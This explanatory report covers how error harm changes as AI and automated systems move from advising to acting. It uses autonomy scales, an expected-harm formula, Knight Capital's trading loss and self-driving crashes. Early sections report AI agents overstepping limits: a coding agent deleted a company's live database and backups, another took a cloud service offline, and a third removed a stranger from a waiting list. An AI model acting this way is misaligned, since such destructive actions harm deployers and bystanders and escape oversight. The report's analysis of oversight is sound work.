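# How the harm from an AI error changes when systems act instead of advise

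## Advising, acting and the parts of expected harm

Some AI systems produce an answer, a score or a draft and leave a person to decide what to do with it. Others run commands, send payments or steer a car themselves. The same model can be used in both ways and be wrong equally often, but its mistakes will usually do different amounts of harm, because in the first case a person has a chance to catch a mistake before it takes effect.

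Suppose a company wants to lower its cloud bill and asks an AI system which of its databases it can do without. The system wrongly answers that a database of live customer orders is left over from testing and can be deleted. If the system is a chat assistant, an engineer reads the answer, probably recognises the database's name, and ignores the advice. If the system instead has access to the company's servers and permission to clean them up, it acts on the same error by deleting the database, and the orders may be gone before anyone reads its answer.

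In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 695 publicly reported failures of deployed AI systems. In one, a coding agent erased the live database of the company PocketOS, together with its backups, in roughly nine seconds. They found that what people could do about a failure depended heavily on how much work the system completed before a person next had a say, as well as on the model.

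### Two modes and the ground between them

In advisory mode, a person decides whether to act on the system's output. In autonomous mode, the output takes effect without a person approving that particular step. Both terms describe how a model is deployed, not the model itself, and a company can move the same model from one mode to the other by changing its permissions.

Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that the field has no standard definition of "agent" and that leading developers stress different properties. OpenAI stresses the independent completion of tasks on a user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses a language model's control over its own process and tools. Tools matter most for questions of harm, so a workable definition is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. An agent can still work in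 advisory mode, as a coding agent does when it must wait for a programmer's consent before every command.

Most deployments fall between only advising and acting entirely alone, and researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, began studying this middle range nearly fifty years ago. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed remote-controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, with particular attention to supervisory control, in which a machine decides and acts alone for short stretches while a person monitors it and occasionally intervenes. Their scale of automation has ten levels. At the lowest, the person does everything. At level five, in the wording that later authors usually reproduce, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level six it gives the person a limited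 time to object and then goes ahead, at level seven it acts first and reports afterwards, and at level ten it decides everything and ignores the person. Advice becomes autonomous action between levels five and six, because from level six onward the computer can act without the person's approval.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. A designer can automate each to a different degree, whereas a single ladder treats automation as one quantity. In the database example, the chat assistant and the agent may be alike in the first three functions, as both read the usage logs, conclude that nobody needs the database and settle on deletion. They differ only in implementation, because the agent deletes the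 database itself while the assistant leaves that to a person.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes an experiment in which people carried out a dynamic control task with different parts of it automated. Automating the implementation helped while the system worked normally, but people who no longer did that part themselves recovered less well when the automation failed. Involving people did not always help, though, since performance was worse when the person and the system generated options together than when either did so alone.

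A more recent scale, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), defines five levels by the role that remains for the user. The paper describes how one agent would behave at each level, given the same model, tools and request (to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States). When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms or completes lines of code, and takes no action the user has not requested or approved. A collaborator divides the plan with the agent and can take over any of its tasks. A consultant gives preferences and feedback, but may be unable to edit the agent's work directly. An approver hears from the agent only when it cannot proceed alone, for instance because it needs a password or a sign-off on a consequential action. An observer can read the activity logs but has no control beyond an emergency off-switch.

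Since the agent's abilities stay the same from one level to the next, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from decisions about capability. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting organisations' in-house agents by risk, adopts the five levels and traces them back through the levels of driving automation to the undersea scale.

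The approver level also shows that one deployment can contain both modes. An agent at this level is autonomous in the many choices it makes unasked and advisory in the few it submits for approval. Wang and colleagues sorted their incidents into two bands and put approvers in the high-autonomy band, so their bands overlap with the two modes but don't match them. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can keep disengaged users from rubber-stamping, which means approving a system's output without checking it. When users do this, the system's advice works as a decision, even if the product's documentation calls it advice.

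Permissions offer another way to draw the scale. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, survey AI agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. They define each level by its read-only tools, its write tools, and the gates that the agent cannot bypass, such as policy checks, approvals and rollback rules. They also separate the authority to propose a change from the authority to execute it. For the company with the unwanted cloud bill, this is the difference between a system that can draft the deletion command and one that can run it. An administrator can check which one the company has.

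### The formula and who controls each factor

The mode alone does not determine how much harm a deployment does. The average harm to expect over a period is a product:

**expected harm = exposure × error rate × execution probability × [(1 − u) × loss + u × repair cost]**

Here *u* is the chance of undoing an executed error in time. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) gives a closely related formula for a single decision, without separate terms for exposure and repair.

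Exposure is the number of decisions, tasks or miles that the system handles in the period. Deployers control it by choosing where to switch the system on, and users by choosing how often to use it. If a product grows from a thousand customers to a million and nothing else changes, its expected harm also grows a thousandfold.

The error rate is the share of the system's outputs or decisions that are wrong, whether or not anyone acts on them. It depends mostly on the developer, who trains and tests the model, although a deployer can raise it by assigning tasks the model is unsuited for. Conventional benchmarks, which score how accurately a system completes tasks, help a deployer estimate this factor but provide little information about the others.

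Execution probability is the chance that a wrong output takes effect before anyone stops it. The deployer sets its range through permissions and approval steps, and where it falls in that range depends on how carefully the user checks the outputs, if at all. With full autonomy and no monitoring, it is close to 1.

The loss, or severity, is the harm an executed error does if it isn't corrected. Much of it depends on the task, but a deployer can cap it with spending limits, narrow credentials or a test copy of the data. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to carry out intended actions. An agent that runs unsupervised all day with only a calculator has a great deal of autonomy but can do very little damage. One that can browse the web and execute code, but asks before it acts, has little autonomy but can do much more damage. Tools mainly affect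 the loss, and user involvement mainly affects the execution probability.

Reversibility covers both *u* and the repair cost. Deployers improve it with backups, delays and logs, and users improve it by noticing errors early. Wang and colleagues argue that reversibility depends on what the deployer permits the agent to do, and that an interface cannot add it afterwards. An undo button has nothing to restore if a deletion bypasses the recycle bin or also removes the backups.

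The consequence per failure, meaning the average harm per error, is the execution probability multiplied by the expression in brackets. This is the quantity to compare when two deployments have the same error rate.

The factors in the formula need not be independent, as long as execution probability is averaged over all errors, *u* over executed errors, and the loss over executed errors that nobody undoes in time. The formula does assume that correct outputs do no harm, that an error nobody acts on does no harm, and that a repaired error does no harm beyond the work of repairing it. The first assumption can make advisory mode look safer than it is, because it leaves out the harm done when a person rejects correct advice or spoils a result that the system would have got right alone. Feng and colleagues note that this can happen when the material is too complex for the user to follow.

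One system's errors per step can't be compared directly with another's errors per task. An agent that makes errors in 1% of its steps and takes twenty steps per task will make at least one error in about 18% of its tasks, if the errors are independent. An adviser may have the same 1% rate but seldom carry an error forward, because its user checks every step.

Deployers will find these factors hard to estimate precisely, particularly for autonomous systems, where an unchecked error does the most harm. In network and cloud operations, Bilal and colleagues found comparatively strong evidence for agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or run without a person in the loop.

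### The same error rate in both modes

An invented example shows how the factors combine. A company gives an AI system 10,000 tasks, and the system gets 100 of them (1%) wrong. Each error costs $1,000 unless somebody undoes it in time, in which case the repair costs $50.

In advisory mode, the staff act on one wrong suggestion in ten. Because they made the changes themselves and remember them, they undo 80% of these errors in time. In autonomous mode, every error takes effect, and the staff undo only half in time because they learn of them later.

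| | Advisory mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 100 |
| Execution probability | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance of undoing in time (*u*) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average cost of an executed error | 0.2 × $1,000 + 0.8 × $50 = $240 | 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $50 = $525 |
| Consequence per failure | $24 | $525 |
| Expected harm | $2,400 | $52,500 |

The error rate is the same, but the harm is about 22 times as large. Execution accounts for a factor of ten, and weaker reversibility accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.2.

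In the invented example, if the staff in advisory mode get used to the system and act on nine wrong suggestions in ten, the consequence per failure rises from $24 to $216 and the total rises to $21,600, even though the deployment is still nominally advisory. If the company running the autonomous system improves its backups until it can undo every error in time, the total falls by nine-tenths to $5,000. That is still about twice the original advisory total of $2,400, because a hundred repairs at $50 each cost more than the few errors that slip past the staff. To close the gap, the company would also need to stop some errors before they take effect, make repairs cheaper or reduce the number of errors. With a low enough error rate, the autonomous system would be less harmful than the advisory one.

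### What an average hides

The $1,000 loss in the example is an average, and very different patterns of loss can produce it. Suppose 999 out of every 1,000 unrepaired errors cost $100 and the remaining one costs about $900,000. The average is still $1,000, and the expected harm in autonomous mode is still $52,500. But only about 50 errors go unrepaired in a run of 10,000 tasks, so roughly 95% of runs will contain no large loss. In those runs, the company will lose about $7,500 and may reasonably think that the system's errors cost little. In the other 5%, it will lose more than $900,000.

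Real losses have followed this pattern. Srivastava and Sah recount how the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012, after a software error set off automatic orders. Errors in automated systems also tend to occur together, because a single fault can repeat in every task until somebody stops it. The total harm therefore varies far more than it would if each error had a separate cause, and a long period with little harm is weak evidence that the expected harm is small.

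A total also does not show who bears the harm. Wang and colleagues observe that often one person delegates a task, another is harmed when it fails and a third has to repair the damage. In one of their cases, Amazon's coding agent Kiro took a cloud service offline in mainland China for roughly thirteen hours, and the people who lost access had never interacted with the agent. In another, an agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore their place. Publicly reported cases can establish that such harm occurs, but not how often. They still affect how a deployer should estimate the loss term, because a company that counts only its own losses would put the loss from the waiting-list error near zero.

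## Knight Capital and a formula for unchecked execution

In 2012 Knight Capital, a New Jersey brokerage, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August, a fault in its order-routing software led it to buy and sell billions of dollars' worth of shares that its customers had not ordered. A regulator set out the timeline in detail and the firm published its losses, so anyone can check a formula for automation risk against them. Because the router was conventional software that followed fixed rules, the case doesn't show how often AI systems make errors.

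### The events of 1 August 2012

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the country's stock markets, charged Knight with breaking a rule on trading controls. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes in detail the morning and the years of small decisions that led to it.

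Knight's router split customers' orders, known as parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. Knight had rewritten part of the router so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, which opened on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. It also reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

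When Knight still used Power Peg, the function counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the parent order. Knight moved that count to another part of the router in 2005 and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending child orders if activated, even once the parent order was filled.

Knight's staff began installing the new code on the router's eight servers on 27 July, but a technician missed one. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission. When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the reused flag started Power Peg. While the defective function processed 212 parent orders, the router sent millions of child orders in about 45 minutes, resulting in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system recorded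 that the parent orders were complete, but it could not pass this information to the router. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

Knight had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that identified the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not review them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when volumes were high.

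The router stayed connected to the market while technicians looked for the cause. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and Power Peg then started running on those servers too.

### Why sources give different losses

On 2 August Knight Capital (2012) announced that it had traded out of the whole position at a pre-tax loss of approximately $440 million. In its third-quarter results, the company reported a total loss of $461.1 million, made up of $457.6 million in trading losses and $3.5 million in professional fees. Most of the increase came from an upward revision of the trading loss. The $440 million figure in some accounts comes from the first announcement, while the SEC's figure of more than $460 million is consistent with the later total.

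Popper (2012) reported in the *New York Times* that Knight took the loss when it sold the shares it had bought by accident, so it did not lose all of this money during the 45 minutes. Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Sağlam (2021), in *Slow-moving capital and execution costs*, found that the stocks in which Knight built up large holdings rose by about 4% during the glitch, that those it sold heavily fell by about as much, and that prices took a day to return. Knight's own trades had moved prices against it, and its final loss depended partly on how it closed its positions.

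### The Srivastava and Sah model

Srivastava and Sah use Knight to illustrate their formula for the expected loss from a single decision:

**E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]**

F is the event that the system fails, and P(F) is its probability. A is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. H is the event that harm occurs, so P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A. S is the severity of the loss, and E[S | H] is its average when harm occurs.

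The automation level, A, is the highest of three scores. The first is 0 if a person decides, 0.5 if a person approves and 1 if the system decides. The other two measure how hard it is for people to override the system and how slowly they detect its failures. The formula uses the highest score because a single weak point can let a failure through.

The derivation begins by splitting the expected loss into cases with and without harm:

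**E[Loss] = E[Loss | H] × P(H) + E[Loss | not H] × P(not H)**

Srivastava and Sah assume that there is no loss without harm, so only the first term remains. They then split the probability of harm according to whether the system failed:

**P(H) = P(H | F, A) × P(F | A) + P(H | not F, A) × P(not F | A)**

Two further assumptions simplify this line. If harm comes only from failures that take effect, the second term is zero. If the chance of failure does not depend on the level of automation, P(F | A) equals P(F). The probability of harm is then P(F) × P(H | F, A), and multiplying it by the average severity gives the formula.

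The middle factor is hard to observe directly, so Srivastava and Sah look for something that a deployer can measure. They define U as the event that a failed output is executed. Since harm requires execution, every case of harm is also a case of U, and the middle factor becomes a product:

**P(H | F, A) = P(H | U, F, A) × P(U | F, A)**

The paper then assumes that an executed failure is certain to do harm, so the first factor on the right is 1 and the harm term equals P(U | F, A), the execution probability. A deployer can estimate that probability by testing how quickly a kill switch works or whether staff can override the system.

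The equality depends on that last assumption. If only half of executed failures did any harm, the execution probability would be twice the true harm term. The assumption also counts a bad trade as harm once it is executed, even if an exchange cancels it an hour later, so any benefit from cancelling has to go into the severity term.

### Knight's numbers in the formula

For Knight, Srivastava and Sah set automation at about 0.9, use the same number as the probability that a failure leads to harm, and estimate the maximum exposure at $500 million. They then set the formula equal to the loss:

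**$440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million**

This gives a failure probability of about 0.98 for each deployment of new software, which they call near-certain failure.

Knight lost $440 million in a single failure, whereas the formula gives the average loss over all the occasions when a failure was possible. A firm with a 1% chance of losing $440 million each time it deploys software has an expected loss of $4.4 million per deployment. The size of Knight's loss is evidence about severity, but estimating the probability of failure would require a count of the deployments that went well.

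People study Knight's deployment because it failed, so it is not a random draw. Even if it were, one failure in one trial would be compatible with almost any failure probability, since the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. A true probability of 0.98 would mean that nearly all of Knight's deployments failed, which is hard to believe of a router that handled about 1% of US share trading throughout 2011 and 2012.

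The formula's inputs are also a problem. If the final loss of $461.1 million replaces the first estimate, the failure probability is 1.02, which is impossible. With a maximum exposure of $1 billion, it is 0.49. The formula requires an average severity, and a maximum is usually much higher. The SEC describes an earlier failure at Knight, in October 2011, when a trading desk generated live quotes from leftover test data and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The average of the two losses is about $233 million, though two events on different systems are a poor basis for an estimate.

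Srivastava and Sah also calculate what Knight might have lost under two other arrangements. In the first, a kill switch halts trading within five minutes and people must approve anomalous orders. Srivastava and Sah assume these controls lower automation to 0.3 and the harm probability to 0.15. In the second, better testing and staged releases lower the failure probability to 0.1. The last two rows below, added for this report, show the oversight calculation for a firm whose deployments fail 1% of the time.

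| Scenario | Failure probability | Harm probability | Severity | Expected loss per deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight as modelled | 0.98 | 0.9 | $500 million | $441 million |
| More oversight | 0.98 | 0.15 | $500 million | $74 million |
| Better testing | 0.1 | 0.9 | $500 million | $45 million |
| 1% failure rate, original oversight | 0.01 | 0.9 | $500 million | $4.5 million |
| 1% failure rate, more oversight | 0.01 | 0.15 | $500 million | $0.75 million |

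More oversight cuts the expected loss by 83% whatever the failure probability, because the reduction is 1 − 0.15/0.9. The mistake about P(F) therefore doesn't affect the percentage, which follows entirely from the assumed 0.15. Correcting the mistake does reduce the saving, from about $367 million per deployment to $3.75 million. That might still justify the $1 million to $5 million a year that Srivastava and Sah suggest for oversight if the firm deploys software often.

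The result for better testing is less robust, since most of the 90% reduction comes from the starting failure probability of 0.98. A firm whose deployments already fail only once in a hundred times would gain nothing from a testing programme that achieved a failure rate of one in ten. Srivastava and Sah conclude that Knight should have shifted its budget towards deployment controls, even though better testing leaves the smaller loss in their figures. Neither calculation includes the cost of the measures, so they don't show how Knight should have divided its budget. The SEC made the more practical finding that a simple written procedure for double-checking the installation could have revealed the missed server.

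### When the failure rate depends on automation

The assumption that automation leaves the failure rate unchanged is most plausible where one team builds and validates a system and another decides how to deploy it. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that automation could lower the failure rate, if highly automated deployments are tested more rigorously, or raise it, if those deployments handle more decisions and so run into more unusual cases. They concede that heavy automation may itself have discouraged careful testing at Knight. They maintain that deployment choices matter even if automation changes the failure rate, but accept that the split between the two terms would be different.

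Severity may also change with automation, and they leave open whether more automated systems take on work with higher stakes. If *p*, *h* and *s* stand for the failure probability, the harm probability and the average severity, the full effect of a small increase in automation is:

**change in expected loss = (change in *p*) × *h* × *s* + *p* × (change in *h*) × *s* + *p* × *h* × (change in *s*)**

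The Srivastava and Sah model keeps only the middle term, so automation that makes failures more likely to take effect can only raise the expected loss. With all three terms, the loss can also fall. In their Knight figures, going from more oversight back to the original arrangement raises the probability of harm sixfold, from 0.15 to 0.9. If a firm made the same change, its expected loss would not change if its failure rate fell to a sixth of its earlier level and severity stayed the same.

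No data yet show which term dominates. Srivastava and Sah present their work as theory and leave testing to others. They suggest a credible test would need more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from deployments with little automation, and a count of the deployments the incidents came from. It would also need records of failures that people caught before execution, which companies rarely publish.

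### Losses that grow until someone stops them

A formula for one decision requires a definition of a decision, and at Knight several are possible. The same trading loss can be described as one failed deployment that cost $457.6 million, 212 mishandled customer orders at about $2.2 million each, or some 4 million trades at roughly $110 each. In Srivastava and Sah's example of a lender with automated loan approvals, an expected loss of $1,275 per application comes to $1.275 million a month over 1,000 applications. That is a sensible monthly average for the lender, but at Knight a single fault repeated in order after order, and the number of bad trades depended on how long the router kept running.

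In the model, slow detection raises the automation level and therefore the probability of harm, but average severity stays fixed. At Knight, the bad trades began almost as soon as the market opened, so a five-minute kill switch would have reduced the harm but not prevented it. Severity is therefore better written as a function of the time *T* before the system stops. If losses build up at a constant rate *r*, the loss is *r* × *T*.

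Knight's trading losses averaged about $10.2 million a minute over the 45 minutes, close to the $10 million a minute that Popper calculated from the first announcement. The table uses this average to estimate the losses if trading had stopped earlier. The last column instead assumes that the losses per minute rise steadily from zero, so the total grows with the square of the time.

| Router stopped after | Loss at a constant pace | Loss at a steadily rising pace |
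|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10.2 million | $0.2 million |
| 5 minutes | $50.8 million | $5.6 million |
| 45 minutes | $457.6 million | $457.6 million |

Neither column is a record of what happened, because simply dividing by 45 assumes a constant pace. The failed repair spread the fault to more servers, and Knight's orders pushed prices further against the firm as its position grew, so losses probably sped up at some point. But heavy trading at the opening could have concentrated losses in the first few minutes. The division also leaves out that a smaller position would have been easier to sell afterwards.

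If losses build at a constant pace, a five-minute stop limits the loss to $51 million, close to the $74 million average that Srivastava and Sah calculate for more oversight. In their average, however, most failures cost nothing and about one in seven costs $500 million. With a reliable five-minute stop, every failure of this kind costs about $51 million. That difference in risk mattered to Knight, which had to raise $400 million in new equity within a week of the accident.

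To stop a system quickly, staff need to notice that something is wrong and know when to disconnect it. Knight's senior staff saw the position growing at the opening, and technicians then tried to diagnose the fault while the router was still live. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

People could not realistically have approved each order, because Knight made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. An automatic limit could have kept up. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute, and at that pace the account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. Such a limit also acts without anyone's approval, so in this case more automation would have reduced the harm. However, a limit set too low would have interrupted legitimate trading. At an SEC meeting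 after the accident, the industry proposed "kill switches" that exchanges could operate themselves.

### Trades that exchanges could cancel

Knight could undo very few of its router's trades. The New York Stock Exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six, The TRADE reported. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chairman, refused to let exchanges cancel more trades than the existing rules on "clearly erroneous" trades allowed. She argued that Knight should bear the cost of its own mistake and saw no good reason to spread it through the market. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* also describes the rules, under which a trade qualifies only if its price is at least 3%, 5% or 10% away from a reference level, with wider margins for cheaper shares. A program that buys far too many shares at close to the market price can therefore do great damage through trades that remain valid.

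Goldman Sachs was luckier than Knight when, on 20 August 2013, a configuration error turned orders that should have waited for a matching customer into live orders, all priced at $1. The SEC (2015) found that the bank sent about 16,000 of these orders to options exchanges in less than an hour. Goldman had automatic blocks that cut off orders when too many went out at once, but an employee lifted several of them that day. About 1.5 million options contracts traded within minutes of the market opening.

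The exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades because many of the prices were obviously wrong. According to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, Goldman faced a potential loss of $500 million and lost about $38 million, or 8% of that. Srivastava and Sah assume the same $500 million as Knight's maximum exposure. Their formula would give both firms the same expected loss if it used that figure as the severity and the firms had the same failure and execution probabilities.

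## Driving automation from warnings to cars without drivers

An exchange can sometimes cancel a bad trade, but the chance of undoing a driving error in time (*u*) is practically zero once it has killed or seriously injured someone. The harm therefore depends on how often the system makes errors, whether the driver or the car corrects them before impact, and how severe the impact is. When the system only gives warnings, the driver makes nearly all of these corrections, while a car with no one in the driver's seat has to make them alone.

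### The SAE levels

Manufacturers and regulators classify driving automation using J3016, a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. It defines six levels by how the driver and the system divide the work.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over when something fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver, perhaps with warnings or brief emergency braking | Driver | Driver |
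| 1 | Driver, with the system handling either steering or speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System, in certain conditions | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | System, in certain conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, mainly distinguishes Level 2, which it calls driver assistance, from Levels 3 to 5, which it calls automated driving systems. At Level 2, according to NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022), the driver must stay fully engaged even while the system steers and controls speed. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather.

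A collision warning is advice, because nothing happens unless the driver responds. From Level 1 upward, the system steers or brakes without anyone approving each movement, so even a closely supervised Level 2 car is in autonomous mode. Its driver can only override what the car is already doing. The levels don't measure how well a system detects pedestrians, so a Level 4 car could in principle miss more of them than a Level 2 car.

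### One missed pedestrian at four levels

Suppose a car is travelling at 45 mph when a pedestrian steps into the road in plain view, five seconds ahead, and the car's perception software fails to detect her. Firm braking would stop the car in about 95 feet, a distance it covers in 1.4 seconds at 45 mph. The driver or the car must therefore start braking within 3.6 seconds to avoid hitting her.

If the software only warns the driver, the error means that no alarm sounds. The driver is already steering and watching the road, so they have the full 3.6 seconds to respond. The warning is a backup, so losing it matters only if the driver is distracted.

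At Level 2, the car keeps its speed. The driver can still brake, but first has to realise that the car won't. Someone who waits a second and a half to see whether it slows down has about two seconds left to brake, and someone looking at a phone may not react at all.

A Level 3 driver may look away until the system requests a takeover. But a system that has not detected the pedestrian will not request one for that pedestrian, so the driver is little protection against this error. Even an immediate request would leave little time. In the Uber test car described below, the operator once took control three seconds after an alert. With that delay, a driver alerted the moment the pedestrian appeared would have 0.6 seconds left to start braking.

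At Level 4, only the car can prevent the crash, through later sensor readings or a separate emergency brake. But software can brake almost as soon as it detects something, so the car can miss the pedestrian for two seconds and still stop in time. A miss becomes a collision only if it lasts for most of the 3.6 seconds. The execution probability for a miss that long is close to 1, so a Level 4 developer has to make such misses very rare.

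False alarms also do more harm as the system takes over more of the driving, because needless hard braking can cause a rear-end collision, while a needless warning annoys the driver. Developers can make a car quicker to brake for pedestrians, but it may then brake more often when it doesn't need to.

### Williston, Florida, 2016

On 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida. The Tesla passed under the trailer at 74 mph, which sheared off the roof and killed the driver. He had been using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data to reconstruct his trip in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

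Neither Autopilot nor the car's emergency braking detected the truck. Tesla had not designed them to handle crossing traffic, and NHTSA found that no manufacturer it surveyed had designed its emergency braking to do so either. This limitation was therefore known, and only the driver could avoid a crossing truck.

The NTSB calculated that the driver could have seen the truck for up to 10.4 seconds, nearly three times the margin in the pedestrian example. The car recorded no braking or steering in response. His last input was 1 minute and 51 seconds before the crash, when he raised the cruising speed to 74 mph, 9 mph above the limit.

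Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, but the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time, or about 1%. It displayed seven warnings to hold the wheel, and six of them escalated to a chime. None escalated further, and drivers could restart the warning sequence as often as they liked by touching the wheel. The sensor measured only force on the steering wheel, which is weak evidence that a driver is watching the road.

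The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and to the Tesla driver's inattention, which it blamed on overreliance on the automation. It said Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for so long. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways with entry and exit ramps, but the software let him use it on roads without them.

NHTSA found no cases in which the system failed to perform as designed, and closed its own investigation without identifying a defect. The NTSB objected that the design relied on the driver's attention but did too little to keep it. This objection is more relevant to estimating execution probability, because a system can work as designed and still leave its errors unchecked.

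### Tempe, Arizona, 2018

Uber had designed its test cars to drive fixed routes without help, but during development an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene if needed. The operator therefore had much the same job as a Level 2 driver. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the car's data with video of the operator.

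| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
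| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | Car hits the pedestrian at about 39 mph | |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software never classified her as one. Whenever its classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's lane.

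Uber added the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took control, but it did not alert her. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, the software would not brake up to those limits just to reduce the impact. Uber was therefore relying on the operator when she had the least time to react.

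The operator had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Police calculated that the car could brake at 0.92 g. At that rate, it would have needed about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph, a distance it would cover in 1.1 seconds at that speed. She looked up too late for the car to stop fully, even if she had reacted instantly. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named her distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

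About 19 minutes before the crash, the operator had taken control within three seconds when the car alerted her that its automation was disengaging. She could respond to a clear prompt but did not keep watching without one. People who supervise AI in offices and clinics also lapse in this way.

The Volvo that Uber modified came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two companies feared radar interference and conflicting commands to the brakes. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path. Its emergency braking alone avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic. They still suggest that a simple automatic brake could have stopped an error that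 the human supervisor missed, as a working position limit could have at Knight.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. According to the American Association for Justice's *NHTSA, automated driving systems manufacturer Cruise agree to consent order* (2024), the Cruise car braked but could not avoid hitting her, and it stopped with her underneath.

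The car then moved again. Fortune (2024) reported that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and begun to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and severely injuring her. A human driver caused the first collision, but the Cruise software made the outcome worse.

If the Cruise car had stayed where it was, it would have done little more than block a lane, and someone would have had time to check under it. In Williston and Tempe, the person who could have prevented the harm was in the car but not paying attention. The Cruise car had nobody on board to notice the woman before it pulled away. An emergency manoeuvre that is sensible after most crashes can be dangerous when the software has misread the situation, so a developer has to count errors made after an impact as well as those that lead to one.

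Cruise's first written report to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging, although the company had shown the agency a video of it that day. Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty under a consent order that described the omission. California had already suspended Cruise's licence to operate without drivers.

### Waymo's driverless record

These crashes show how automated driving can go wrong, but not how often. The largest public record of driverless cars comes from Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Both numbers include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences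 Waymo publishes.

| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%, those that injured cyclists by 86% and those that injured motorcyclists by 82%. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell from an expected 404 to 15, while front-to-rear injury crashes fell only from an expected 169 to 88.

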